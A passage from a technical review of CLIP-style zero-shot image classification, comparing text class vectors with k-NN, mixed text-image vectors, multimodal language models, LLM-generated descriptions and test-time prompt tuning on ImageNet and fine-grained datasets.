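Volkov and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet without text, giving each validation picture the most common label among its most similar training pictures (k-nearest neighbours, or k-NN). They also repeated the test with random samples of the training set. These are the best accuracies for each sample size, in per cent:

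| Labelled pictures per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All (about 1,300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN accuracy | 46.6 | 67.2 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

SigLIP 2 gets 85.1% with text vectors. For this classifier, a class name in eight templates therefore works better than 250 labelled pictures per class.

k-NN needs far fewer pictures to match the text vectors on other datasets than on ImageNet. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) ran k-NN with OpenAI's CLIP on ten smaller datasets, including car models, aircraft, textures and satellite images. With ViT-L/14, the text vectors averaged 72.9%, while k-NN got 67.2% with four pictures per class and 73.1% with eight. ImageNet has many more classes than any of these datasets, which gives k-NN more chances to find a misleading neighbour,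 and its class names are probably easier for the text encoder than the names of aircraft variants.

With all of ImageNet's training pictures, k-NN has about 1,300 reference points per class, and its boundaries can bend around unusual members. Even so, it beats SigLIP 2's single text vector per class by only 1.5 points. Much of that lead may come from learning the dataset's labelling habits, because it almost disappears on the cleaner subset of ImageNet:

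| Model | All images: text | All images: k-NN | Cleaner subset: text | Cleaner subset: k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 77.0 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
| SigLIP | 83.0 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 84.6 | 85.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

OpenAI's original CLIP is the exception. Its k-NN accuracy stays more than two points ahead, so faulty text vectors could explain more of its errors.

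k-NN isn't a perfect test, since it has faults of its own. The most similar picture may match the background and not the object, and a wrong label on a neighbour leads directly to a wrong answer. ImageNet's "ram" class, for example, contains both domestic rams and wild bighorn sheep, so a bighorn can easily have neighbours labelled "ram".

### Varied classes often do better with text

Volkov and colleagues conclude that classes with high visual diversity are among those that benefit more from text. This is nearly the opposite of what should happen if varied classes needed more than one vector, since k-NN should then help them most. The gap between text and images is often 30 to 50 points, in either direction.

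Volkov and colleagues' clearest example of a diverse class is "wig". Its k-NN accuracy differs greatly between about 50 and about 1,300 reference pictures per class, which they attribute to a shortage of examples for such a varied class. They don't give a correlation between diversity and the advantage of text, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

This is consistent with the finding that more varied classes have lower accuracy. Suppose text vectors get 90% on a uniform class and 70% on a varied one, while k-NN gets 93% and 55%. Accuracy is lower on the varied class for both, but it drops 38 points for k-NN and 20 for text. k-NN needs a labelled example that resembles each unusual picture, and in a varied class the same number of examples has to cover more appearances. The text encoder doesn't depend on those examples, because it learned the word "wig" from captions for pictures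 of many kinds of wig.

Varied classes seem to be hard for CLIP, but they can be at least as hard for a classifier with hundreds of reference points. This counts against the argument that CLIP struggles with these classes because it has one vector for each.

Text vectors and k-NN on example pictures fail on different classes, so Volkov and colleagues combined them. Their method compares the precision of the two answers, meaning the share of pictures assigned to a class that belong there, measured on training pictures. If the text vectors give "car" and k-NN gives "truck", it compares the text vectors' precision for "car" with k-NN's precision for "truck" and picks the answer with the higher one. This raises accuracy to 86.9%, about a third of a percentage point above k-NN alone.

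Using the correct labels to choose the best template or number of neighbours for each picture would raise accuracy much further, to 95.6%. This figure overstates the potential gain because, with so many attempts per picture, one will sometimes be right by luck.

### Classifiers that learn one vector per class

Conventional ImageNet classifiers also have one vector per class, and they can be more accurate than SigLIP 2 with either text or k-NN. Volkov and colleagues report 88.4% for EfficientNet-L2 and 90.1% for EVA-02, so a model can reach 90% accuracy with one vector per class.

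When scored on the labels corrected by Kisel and colleagues, EVA-02's lead over the largest SigLIP 2 shrinks from 6.0 to 2.9 points. But on images with a single class and a confirmed label, EVA-02 classifies 96.4% correctly and SigLIP 2 92.6%, so EVA-02 makes about half as many errors.

Training also adjusted EVA-02's image features, as it did AlexNet's, so a fairer test leaves the features alone and changes only the vectors. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, ran such a test on 12 datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14, starting from a fact about the scores. If $P$ projects an image embedding $z$ onto the subspace spanned by the text vectors $w_c$, then

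$$z \cdot w_c = (Pz)\cdot w_c$$

Zero-shot CLIP therefore does not use anything outside this subspace, which has at most ten of the 768 dimensions when there are ten classes. It could fail because the unused dimensions contain information needed to classify the image, or because the text vectors are in the wrong places within the subspace.

Zeng discarded the ignored dimensions and replaced each text vector with the average of its class's projected training images. This was much more accurate than zero-shot CLIP and, on some datasets such as Food-101, even more accurate than using averages in the full space. So for most of these datasets, the text vectors span useful directions but are badly placed as class vectors. The test can't show this for ImageNet because its 1,000 text vectors span the whole space, leaving no dimensions to discard.

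### Mixing text and image vectors

The average of a few pictures is a poor class vector, because it depends heavily on which pictures happen to be in the sample. Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Project and Mix*, analyse what happens when it is mixed with the text vector. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the average of $n$ pictures and $1-\lambda$ the weight of the text vector $w_c$. The expected squared distance between the mixture and the true mean $\mu_c$ of the class's image embeddings is

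$$\text{error} = (1-\lambda)^2\,\lVert w_c-\mu_c\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{D_c}{n}$$

Here $D_c$ is the variance of the class, the same measure of diversity that Moayeri and colleagues used. The first term is the error from the text vector's position, which doesn't shrink however many pictures there are. The second is the error from having a small sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

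$$\lambda^* = \frac{\lVert w_c-\mu_c\rVert^2}{\lVert w_c-\mu_c\rVert^2 + D_c/n}$$

For a class with a variance of 0.6 and a text vector at a squared distance of 0.2 from the true mean, the errors are:

| Pictures (invented values) | Text alone | Pictures alone | Best weight for the pictures | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 84% | 0.03 |

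Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a fixed guess. A class with twice the variance needs twice as many pictures for an equally accurate average, which is another reason varied classes may do better with text when examples are scarce.

The formula measures distance, however, and not confusion between classes. It counts the whole modality gap as an error, although the part of the gap that all classes share can't make CLIP prefer one class to another. Zeng's method, DEFTS, reduces this problem by building the subspace from the differences between each text vector and their average. It also estimates the weights from the data, by comparing how much pictures of the same class differ with how far their averages lie from the text. These are Zeng's average accuracies over the 12 datasets, in per cent:

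| Labelled pictures per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Average of the pictures | 50.9 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| DEFTS | 77.1 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

DEFTS keeps one vector per class and leaves the image encoder unchanged, yet with 16 pictures per class it removes nearly two fifths of the errors. When Zeng fixed the weights at half text and half pictures, accuracy with 16 pictures was only 80.3%. Keeping that much of the text vector lowered accuracy by over four points, as one would expect if that vector's position were a source of error.

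Text is much more useful on some fine-grained datasets than on others. With two pictures per class, the average of the pictures gets 59.0% on car models, while text gets 76.6%. On flowers, the average gets 92.8% and text gets 78.4%. DEFTS beats both on each dataset, with 81.6% on cars and 95.1% on flowers.

Goswami and colleagues combine two classifiers, each with one vector per class. One is their mixture of text and images, and the other is built from image embeddings alone. With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, average accuracy on 15 datasets rises from 53.2% to 80.9%. The largest gain is on Lego bricks, where names such as "Plate 1×2" are poor prompts and accuracy rises from 8.9% to 85.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet rises only from 68.8% to 72.5%, so the text vectors for its classes may already be fairly well placed.

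Accuracy on aircraft variants rises from 24.8% to 50.6%, so almost half the pictures are still misclassified. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.4% for a specialised classifier on the same dataset, so the pictures contain enough information to tell most variants apart. Sixteen examples may be too few, but CLIP's image features probably also lack some of the detail that separates the variants.

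### Models that read the picture and the class names together

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. The prompt can list all the classes, and the model never compares the picture with a class vector computed in advance. If fixed class vectors were the main cause of CLIP's errors, these models should do better than CLIP.

Many of them use the image encoder of a CLIP-like model, which makes the comparison more informative. *CARPE* (2026) tested three on four datasets and found that they did significantly worse than the CLIP models they were built on. Kisel and colleagues compared newer ones on 625 ImageNet classes, using the best prompting method for each. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

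| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (the size on which Qwen3-VL is built) | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 |

Qwen3-VL is ten points less accurate than SigLIP 2 even on the corrected labels. This doesn't show that fixed class vectors are better, because a multimodal model can also fail for reasons unrelated to recognition. In Kisel and colleagues' tests with the full list of 1,000 classes, 10.5% of Qwen3-VL's answers and 26.8% of those from LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, were not on the list. Replacing each unlisted answer with the listed name closest in meaning raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%.

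The choice of wrong options has an even larger effect. GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing between the right class and three random ones, 90.7% when the other three were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and about 75% when choosing among all 1,000 classes. Like CLIP, GPT-4o rarely confuses unrelated things, so a test with random options misses most of its errors.

Without a list of classes to choose from, scores on fine-grained classes depend mostly on how specific an answer has to be. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) asked 13 models what was in pictures of car models and aircraft variants. The exact class name appeared in 12.9% of the best model's answers and in at most 2.3% of the others'. With the class list, CLIP gets 51.7% on these datasets and SigLIP gets 69.2%. When a language model judged whether each answer fitted the label,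 instead of checking for the exact name, the score of one version of LLaVA-OneVision rose from 0% to 76.7%, presumably because the judge accepted answers such as "car", which are correct but don't distinguish one car model from another.

Labelled examples help multimodal models more than they help CLIP. Garosi and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL a prompt containing the examples most similar to the picture being classified. With 16 examples, drawn from a pool of 16 pictures per class, its average accuracy on the ten datasets rose from 61.3% to 79.0%. CLIP with ViT-L/14 rose from 72.9% to 79.8% when its text scores were combined with similarities to pictures from the same kind of pool. k-NN with the encoder that selected Qwen2-VL's examples got only 64.8%, so Qwen2-VL was doing more than copying the most common label among them. With examples, the two approaches were about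 equally accurate, so avoiding fixed class vectors brought no clear advantage here.

Multimodal language models still have trouble telling closely related species apart. Yu and colleagues gave InternVL3, an open multimodal model, multiple-choice questions about birds. It answered 99.8% correctly when choosing between broad groups such as birds and insects, 90.8% between genera, and 61.2% between species of the same genus. They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and concluded that current models are still inadequate at fine-grained recognition.

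Yu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' image features to find out where the errors come from. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL got 94.8% on multiple-choice questions, while the linear classifier got 62.1%. They attribute the errors to the image features, but the two figures are hard to compare because the linear classifier had to choose among all the aircraft variants and Qwen2.5-VL only among a few options.

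The result is reversed on satellite pictures of aircraft. A linear classifier on the features of LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, got 94.8%, while LLaVA itself got 60.3% on easier multiple-choice questions. One vector per class was enough to separate the aircraft types well, but LLaVA often failed to connect the features with the right names, so a model can have this fault even without fixed text vectors.

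*G2D* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines CLIP with a multimodal model. If CLIP gives its top class a probability of at least 70%, G2D accepts that class. Otherwise it passes the three to ten likeliest classes, with their probabilities, to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which must choose one of them. On eight datasets, CLIP with ViT-B/16 averages 59.4%, Qwen3-VL alone 63.1%, and the combination 68.9%. The shortlist helps Qwen3-VL partly by keeping its answers valid. Without restrictions, about 30% of its answers on car models and aircraft variants are not class names.

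When one of the two models misclassifies a picture, the other classifies it correctly over half the time, so another model can recognise many of the pictures that CLIP gets wrong. But Qwen3-VL has a newer image encoder than CLIP, so some of the improvement may come from the encoder rather than from processing the class names alongside the picture.

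## Describing a class with more text or with several vectors

The easiest remedies change only the text and leave both of CLIP's encoders as they are. A user can add descriptions of a class, names of its subclasses, or a list of ways its members can look. Most of these methods still average the text into one vector per class. A few keep many vectors and use the image to decide which ones count. Comparing the results of the two approaches gives some idea of how much the number of vectors matters.

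### Averaged descriptions

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, introduced a method that other researchers call DCLIP. It has three steps:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model, which features distinguish the class in a photo.
2. Add each feature to the class name, as in "tiger, which has stripes", and embed the phrase.
3. Average the picture's similarities to all of a class's phrases, and choose the class with the highest average.

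Averaging the similarities amounts to using one averaged vector, so DCLIP tests richer text while still representing each class with a single vector. With ViT-B/16, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.1% to 68.0%. This gain overstates the benefit of the descriptions because the 64.1% baseline uses class names without any template. When Shao and colleagues ran both methods, the descriptions scored 67.9%, and the standard 80 templates, which contain no class-specific information, scored 68.2%.

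GPT-3 also receives only the class name. For "Vespa", an ImageNet class of scooters, it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. For "jackfruit", its description included taste and smell.

### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the content of the descriptions matters at all. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps DCLIP's sentence frame but fills it with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj". Each class gets 30 of these phrases, and the rest works as before. These are average accuracies over eight datasets with the ViT-B/32 encoder, in per cent:

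| Text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}." | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's descriptions (DCLIP) | 58.6 |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptions, shared by all classes | 58.2 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.6 |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.0 |

Random text helped as much as real descriptions. With two other encoders, DCLIP was ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

CLIP makes some use of the descriptions, since giving a class another class's descriptions lowered accuracy below that of the plain template. Accuracy fell by almost ten points on satellite images but hardly changed on bird species or on breeds of cat and dog, perhaps because a description of one bird fits most other birds and so can't do much to tell them apart.

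Adding GPT-3 descriptions can make similar classes harder to separate. DCLIP, which uses such descriptions, lowered accuracy on car models from 58.5% to 57.1%. Roth and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 described different BMWs in much the same way, which made their class vectors more similar.

It is less clear why random text helps. Roth and colleagues think that averaging over many variants of a prompt gives a more reliable estimate of what the class name means. They also added random noise directly to the class vectors. This did not help, as expected, because noise spread evenly around a vector mostly cancels out in the average. The random words must therefore shift the average in a useful direction, though each class still has only one vector.

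Naming the broader category, as in "A photo of a food: a {class}.", worked slightly better than either method. It raised the average to 59.0%, although it applied to only five of the eight datasets. On satellite images, where the class names include "Industrial" and "Residential", accuracy rose from 40.8% to 48.9%.

### Subclass names

Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, replaced each class with a list of its subclasses. Their method works like this:

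1. List the subclasses of each class, using an existing hierarchy or GPT-3.
2. Run zero-shot classification over all the subclasses together.
3. Multiply each subclass's probability by the probability of its parent class from an ordinary run.
4. Find the subclass with the highest product and answer with its parent class.

A class can win here through any one of several vectors. The results depend heavily on where the subclass names come from, as these accuracies with ViT-L/14 show, in per cent:

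| Dataset | Class names | Subclasses from GPT-3 | True subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR20 (broad versions of CIFAR-100's classes) | 59.6 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| ObjectNet (household objects, grouped) | 53.1 | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Entity13 (broad ImageNet classes) | 77.5 | 78.1 | 92.6 |
| Living17 (groups of animals) | 91.1 | 91.6 | 93.8 |

One CIFAR20 class, "large man-made outdoor things", covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. No picture looks like a typical member of such a class, so several vectors should help. But the class name is also very unhelpful, and the table can't show how much of the gain comes from several vectors and how much from better words.

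Using the true subclasses also reveals what the dataset contains. With subclasses generated by GPT-3 without that information, the gain was between zero and two points on most of the datasets that Novack and colleagues tested. Car and truck are much narrower classes than "large man-made outdoor things", so the large gains in the last column are probably little evidence of how much subclasses would help with car and truck.

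Moayeri and colleagues tried CHiLS on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with about 10,000 subclasses, and got an accuracy of 0.1%. They suspect rounding errors, because probabilities spread over so many options become tiny. If they are right, the low accuracy comes from a technical fault and is not evidence against using subclasses.

### Weighted templates and clusters of prompts

Shao and colleagues give more weight to templates that work well for the weakest classes. For each template, they label the test pictures with CLIP's own predictions, calculate every class's margin from those labels, and average the margins of the worst tenth of classes. They turn these averages into weights with a softmax and drop templates whose weight is below the median. They also use GPT-3 to write descriptions for the worst tenth of classes. The method needs unlabelled pictures as well as text.

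Most of the benefit comes from the descriptions. With ViT-B/16, the full method raised accuracy on the ten worst ImageNet classes from 1.2% to 5.2%, but without the descriptions it reached only 1.6%. One reason may be that the template weights barely differ. If one template's average margin is 0.01 higher than another's, the softmax gives it only 1% more weight. Overall accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. When Shao and colleagues added descriptions to more than about 30% of the classes, accuracy on the worst classes stopped improving or fell.

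Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, object to averaging text vectors because CLIP's image embeddings form clusters, for example around dogs photographed near water. They start with vectors from 50 prompts per class and train them on labelled pictures so that each specialises in part of the class. The class score is a weighted sum of the picture's similarities to these vectors. Because the learned weights are the same for every picture, this is equivalent to comparing the picture with one combined vector per class. The clusters can influence the training, but any improvement in accuracy comes from a better single vector.

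### Keeping only the closest descriptions

Moayeri and colleagues designed their method so that the boundary between two classes can bend:

1. Ask Vicuna-13B, an open language model, for attributes of each class. The questions cover its kinds, the states it can be in, its visual features, its usual backgrounds, and objects that often appear with it. Other attributes apply to every class, such as regions, countries, income levels and general adjectives like "small", "old" and "striped".
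2. Combine each attribute with the class name and embed the result, averaging over the 80 templates. This gives each class hundreds of vectors.
3. For each picture, calculate the similarity to every vector, and average only the 16 highest similarities for each class.
4. Choose the class with the highest average.

As a formula, the score of class $c$ for a picture $v$ is

$$s_c(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w\,\in\,N_k(v,c)} v^{\top} w, \qquad k = 16$$

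where $N_k(v,c)$ contains the $k$ vectors of class $c$ that are most similar to $v$. This set changes from picture to picture, so the vectors don't collapse into one average. For the pear smoothie that CLIP had taken for moss, the closest descriptions included "pear smoothie" and "pear juice", and the method classified it correctly.

Menon and Vondrick had tried something similar by hand. GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo, so they wrote more sets of descriptions with a kimono or a dashiki and labeled an image "wedding" if any one of the sets matched it best. This greatly improved accuracy on weddings outside the Western tradition.

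Here is how Moayeri and colleagues' method compares with averaging, using ViT-B/16, in per cent:

| Test | 80 templates | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP | 16 closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.5 | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet, worst fifth of classes | 34.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| Dollar Street | 51.5 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Dollar Street, worst income group | 34.8 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| GeoDE | 90.2 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
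| Flowers | 66.1 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Aircraft variants | 31.3 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

Most of the gains over the 80 templates are between one and three points, and accuracy on pets falls slightly. Keeping several vectors isn't always the reason for a gain. On GeoDE, random words produce most of the gain, and on flowers, DCLIP's single averaged vector does equally well. The results on ImageNet and Dollar Street are better evidence for keeping several vectors, because averaging there barely helps or lowers accuracy.

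To separate the effect of the text from the effect of how it is combined, Moayeri and colleagues added types of attribute one at a time and scored the same text in three ways. Accuracy kept rising when they used the 16 vectors closest to the image, and levelled off when they averaged the vectors. It fell with the CHiLS procedure, because CHiLS assumes that subclasses don't overlap, whereas a pear can be both sliced and in a bowl. Choosing the vectors closest to each image therefore helps, at least when the list of attributes is long.

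### How many vectors to keep

The number $k$ sets how much a single good match can achieve. This invented example has four descriptions per class and shows the resulting choice for three values of $k$:

| Picture (invented values) | Similarities to "fox" texts | Similarities to "wolf" texts | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic fox | 0.30, 0.24, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.26, 0.25 | fox ✓ | fox ✓ | wolf ✗ |
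| Wolf in snow | 0.30, 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.28, 0.27 | fox ✗ | wolf ✓ | wolf ✓ |

With $k=4$, the method is plain averaging, and it misclassifies the Arctic fox because most fox descriptions don't fit it. With $k=1$, one misleading description is enough to make the method classify an ordinary wolf as a fox.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. As they lowered $k$ from full averaging, overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst 5% of classes both rose at first. After that, overall accuracy fell while the worst classes kept improving. A user who cares most about the worst classes can therefore choose a smaller $k$ and accept more errors on other classes.

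Roth and colleagues tested DCLIP using only the best-matching description ($k=1$). Average accuracy on 11 datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% of a plain template. They took this as a sign that CLIP can't use the descriptions' meaning. The drop may partly reflect the choice of $k=1$, since a single misleading description can then determine a class's score.

### Small gains and large gaps

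The gains are small compared with the drops they are meant to reverse, which reach 67 points for puréed pears. But Moayeri and colleagues also give examples of large gains, such as from 46% to 74% on king penguins and from 50% to 72% on pipe organs.

On average, the gaps hardly close. This table shows how far accuracy on the weakest groups lies below overall accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results with ViT-B/16:

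| Weakest groups | 80 templates | 16 closest |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, each class's worst subpopulation | 26.1 | 26.4 |
| Breeds, each class's worst subpopulation | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| Dollar Street, worst income group | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Part of each subpopulation gap is due to chance, which no method can remove. But if the gaps came mainly from having too few vectors, using hundreds per class should have narrowed them by more than about a point.

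With BLIP-2, even the small advantage for poorer homes is doubtful. The 16 closest vectors raised accuracy on the worst income group from 31.9% to 32.8%, but random words raised it to 33.1%.

Several well-placed vectors might still help much more than these results show. The language model may miss the attributes that matter, and CLIP's text encoder may misplace a phrase such as "peeled pear", just as it can misplace a class name. The attributes that the language model does list seem fairly sound. Moayeri and colleagues checked 300 and found 2.7% uninformative and none wrong, although elsewhere the language model listed the gibbon, an ape, as a monkey.

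### Whether CLIP responds to the details

Random words could work as well as real descriptions because CLIP's predictions depend little on anything beyond the class name. Gare and colleagues tested this by removing the class names. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, DCLIP's descriptions scored 59.5% on ImageNet with the class names and 15.5% without them.

An accuracy of 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the descriptions carry some information. The test is also hard, because a phrase such as "four legs" fits hundreds of ImageNet classes and even a person couldn't name the animal from it. But the result rules out the view that DCLIP recognises an object mainly by its listed features, which Menon and Vondrick suggest by presenting the best-matching features as an explanation of each answer.

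Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, found a similar drop on three datasets and three encoders, from an average of 78.2% with class names to 24.3% with descriptions alone. They also found that, on six datasets, replacing the right class name with a wrong one lowered the cosine similarity by an average of 0.059. Keeping the right name but adding a mismatched description, such as "bird with blue wheels", lowered it by only 0.0023. On flowers, the mismatched descriptions scored slightly higher than the matching ones.

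Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 often decide CLIP's answer, so a change of 0.0023 will rarely affect it. However, the 0.059 is an average over all wrong names, including very distant ones such as "car" for a bird. The names of two similar species make much less difference, so a good description might change CLIP's answer.

### Descriptions chosen with the help of pictures

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, argue that descriptions do help if they separate the likeliest classes. For example, "is a seabird" fits both an albatross and a penguin, but "sailing through the air" fits only the albatross. Their method takes three steps:

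1. Use the class names to find the likeliest classes for the picture, usually three.
2. For each of these, search a pool of descriptions for those that fit its labelled reference pictures better than the reference pictures of the other candidates, and keep the best five.
3. Combine the picture's similarity to the class name with its similarities to the five descriptions, which don't contain the name.

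Because the class name appears only once, averaging over many versions of it can't explain an improvement. These are some of the accuracies with ViT-B/32, in per cent:

| Text | ImageNet | EuroSAT (satellite images) | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 61.9 | 40.9 | 62.8 |
| With GPT-3's descriptions of each class | 62.0 | 43.3 | 63.0 |
| With five selected from GPT-3's descriptions | 62.6 | 49.9 | 66.4 |
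| With five selected from a random pool | 62.2 | 40.8 | 66.1 |

On satellite images, the meaning of the descriptions clearly matters, because selecting from a random pool brings no gain. On flowers, the random pool does almost as well as the real descriptions, so most of that gain must come from the labelled pictures used in the selection. On ImageNet, selection adds only about half a point to GPT-3's own descriptions. Ma and colleagues also report the best result over different weights for the class name, so all the rows with descriptions are slightly better than they would be in practice.

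When they put the class name into every description, as DCLIP does, their best accuracy on ImageNet was 63.5%, compared with 63.3% for WaffleCLIP's random words. On satellite images, accuracy was 58.6% with up to 20 descriptions per class and 44.5% with up to 50, so the choice of descriptions can matter a lot there.

Gare and colleagues also choose attributes from pictures. A language model will describe strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless drawings. They therefore score a large pool of attributes against labelled pictures and keep the ones that best identify each class. Without class names, the five best attributes per class from GPT-3's pool reached 19.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.5% for the attributes GPT-3 itself assigned to each class. A larger pool raised accuracy to 23.8%.

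With the entire ranked list and 16 labelled pictures per class, accuracy without class names rose to 45.5%. But the weighted attributes again add up to one vector per class, fitted to labelled pictures. The result suggests that attribute vectors can be combined into a fairly good class vector, but it does not show whether the individual words describe what is in a given picture.

Most of the advantage disappeared when the class names were put back in the prompts. The selected attributes scored 59.5% with five per class and 60.8% with a hundred, against 59.5% for DCLIP. On ImageNet-Sketch, a hundred attributes raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.3%. But Gare and colleagues selected these attributes on ordinary ImageNet photos, so the figures don't measure how much selecting them on sketches would help.

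### Choosing a template for each picture

Volkov and colleagues tried the simplest way of keeping several vectors per class. They put ImageNet's 1,000 class names into eight templates, kept all 8,000 text vectors, and gave each picture the class of the nearest one. SigLIP 2 classified 83.9% of pictures correctly this way, compared with 85.0% when they averaged each class's eight vectors. Taking the most common class among the 11 nearest vectors gave 84.4%. On the cleaner subset of ImageNet, averaging also beat using the nearest vector, 92.9% to 91.9%, so label errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

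This agrees with the drop Roth and colleagues saw when they used only the best description. The templates are a weaker test of the within-class argument than the attributes, because templates such as "a origami {class name}" describe ways of depicting an object rather than the different forms it can take.

Volkov and colleagues also calculated what would happen if someone who knew the correct label picked the best of the eight templates for each picture. Accuracy would be 92.0%, seven points above averaging. It is tempting to read this as the gain available from adapting the text to each picture, but much of it is luck. Suppose a picture is so close to the boundary between two classes that every template chooses between them at random. No real method could get more than half of such pictures right. With eight independent templates, however, at least one would give the right answer for

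$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 99.6\%$$

of them. Real templates often agree with one another, so the effect is smaller than this, but it always raises the figure.

Label errors also inflate the accuracy obtained by choosing the best template for each image. ReImageNet's annotators judged that the original label fits only about 88% of the validation images. So if SigLIP 2 reaches 92% on the original labels, the template counted as "best" must give a wrong answer for at least 4% of the images.

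## Adjusting the classifier to each test image

Picking the best template for each picture requires knowing the correct class, so a practical method needs another signal. It can use a network trained on labelled examples to adapt the prompt to each picture, or compare CLIP's predictions on several crops. Either approach could in principle treat an Arctic fox differently from a red fox, which a fixed class vector can't do.

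### Prompts that depend on the picture

CoCoOp, which Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the first approach. It extends their earlier method CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from labelled pictures. CoOp uses the same learned vectors for every test picture. In CoCoOp, a small network computes another vector from the picture's embedding. CoCoOp adds this vector to each of the learned ones, so the text encoder produces new class vectors for each picture.

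*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested CoOp and CoCoOp with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. On ten smaller datasets, most of them fine-grained, zero-shot CLIP averaged 55.9%, CoOp 56.4% and CoCoOp 57.4%. On four variants of ImageNet with unusual pictures, CoOp averaged 42.5% and CoCoOp 42.6%, and on ImageNet CoCoOp was 1.7 points worse than CoOp. Making the prompt depend on the picture, as CoCoOp does, therefore gained at most one point. CoCoOp's network learns its adjustments from labelled classes, and they may not suit other classes or kinds of picture.

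### Test-time prompt tuning

Test-time adaptation changes a classifier during use, from unlabelled test pictures alone. The best-known method that works on one picture at a time is test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Manli Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works like this:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the picture, mainly by cropping and flipping it. With the original, this gives 64 views.
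2. Classify each view with CLIP.
3. Keep the tenth of the views on which CLIP is most confident.
4. Average the class probabilities over these views.
5. Change the prompt's word vectors by one gradient step that makes the average more confident.
6. Compute new class vectors from the changed prompt and classify the original picture with them.
7. Reset the prompt before the next picture.

TPT measures confidence by entropy:

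$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 1.10. This invented example has five views of a pickup, of which the method keeps three:

| View (invented values) | truck | car | bus | Entropy | Kept |
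|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 42% | 50% | 8% | 0.91 | no |
| Load bed | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.38 | yes |
| Side | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.75 | yes |
| Cab | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.69 | yes |
| Sky | 34% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | no |
| Average of the kept views | 60% | 36% | 4% | 0.80 | |

Zero-shot CLIP labels the whole picture a car, but "truck" has the highest probability in the averaged prediction. The gradient step lowers the entropy of that average by making "truck" more likely. If the step is large enough, CLIP then labels the whole picture a truck.

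Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, worked out what the step does to each score. Let $z_i(a)$ be the score of class $a$ on view $i$ before the softmax, $p_i(a)$ the resulting probability, $q(a)$ the average probability of the class, and $n$ the number of kept views. The step pushes $z_i(a)$ in proportion to

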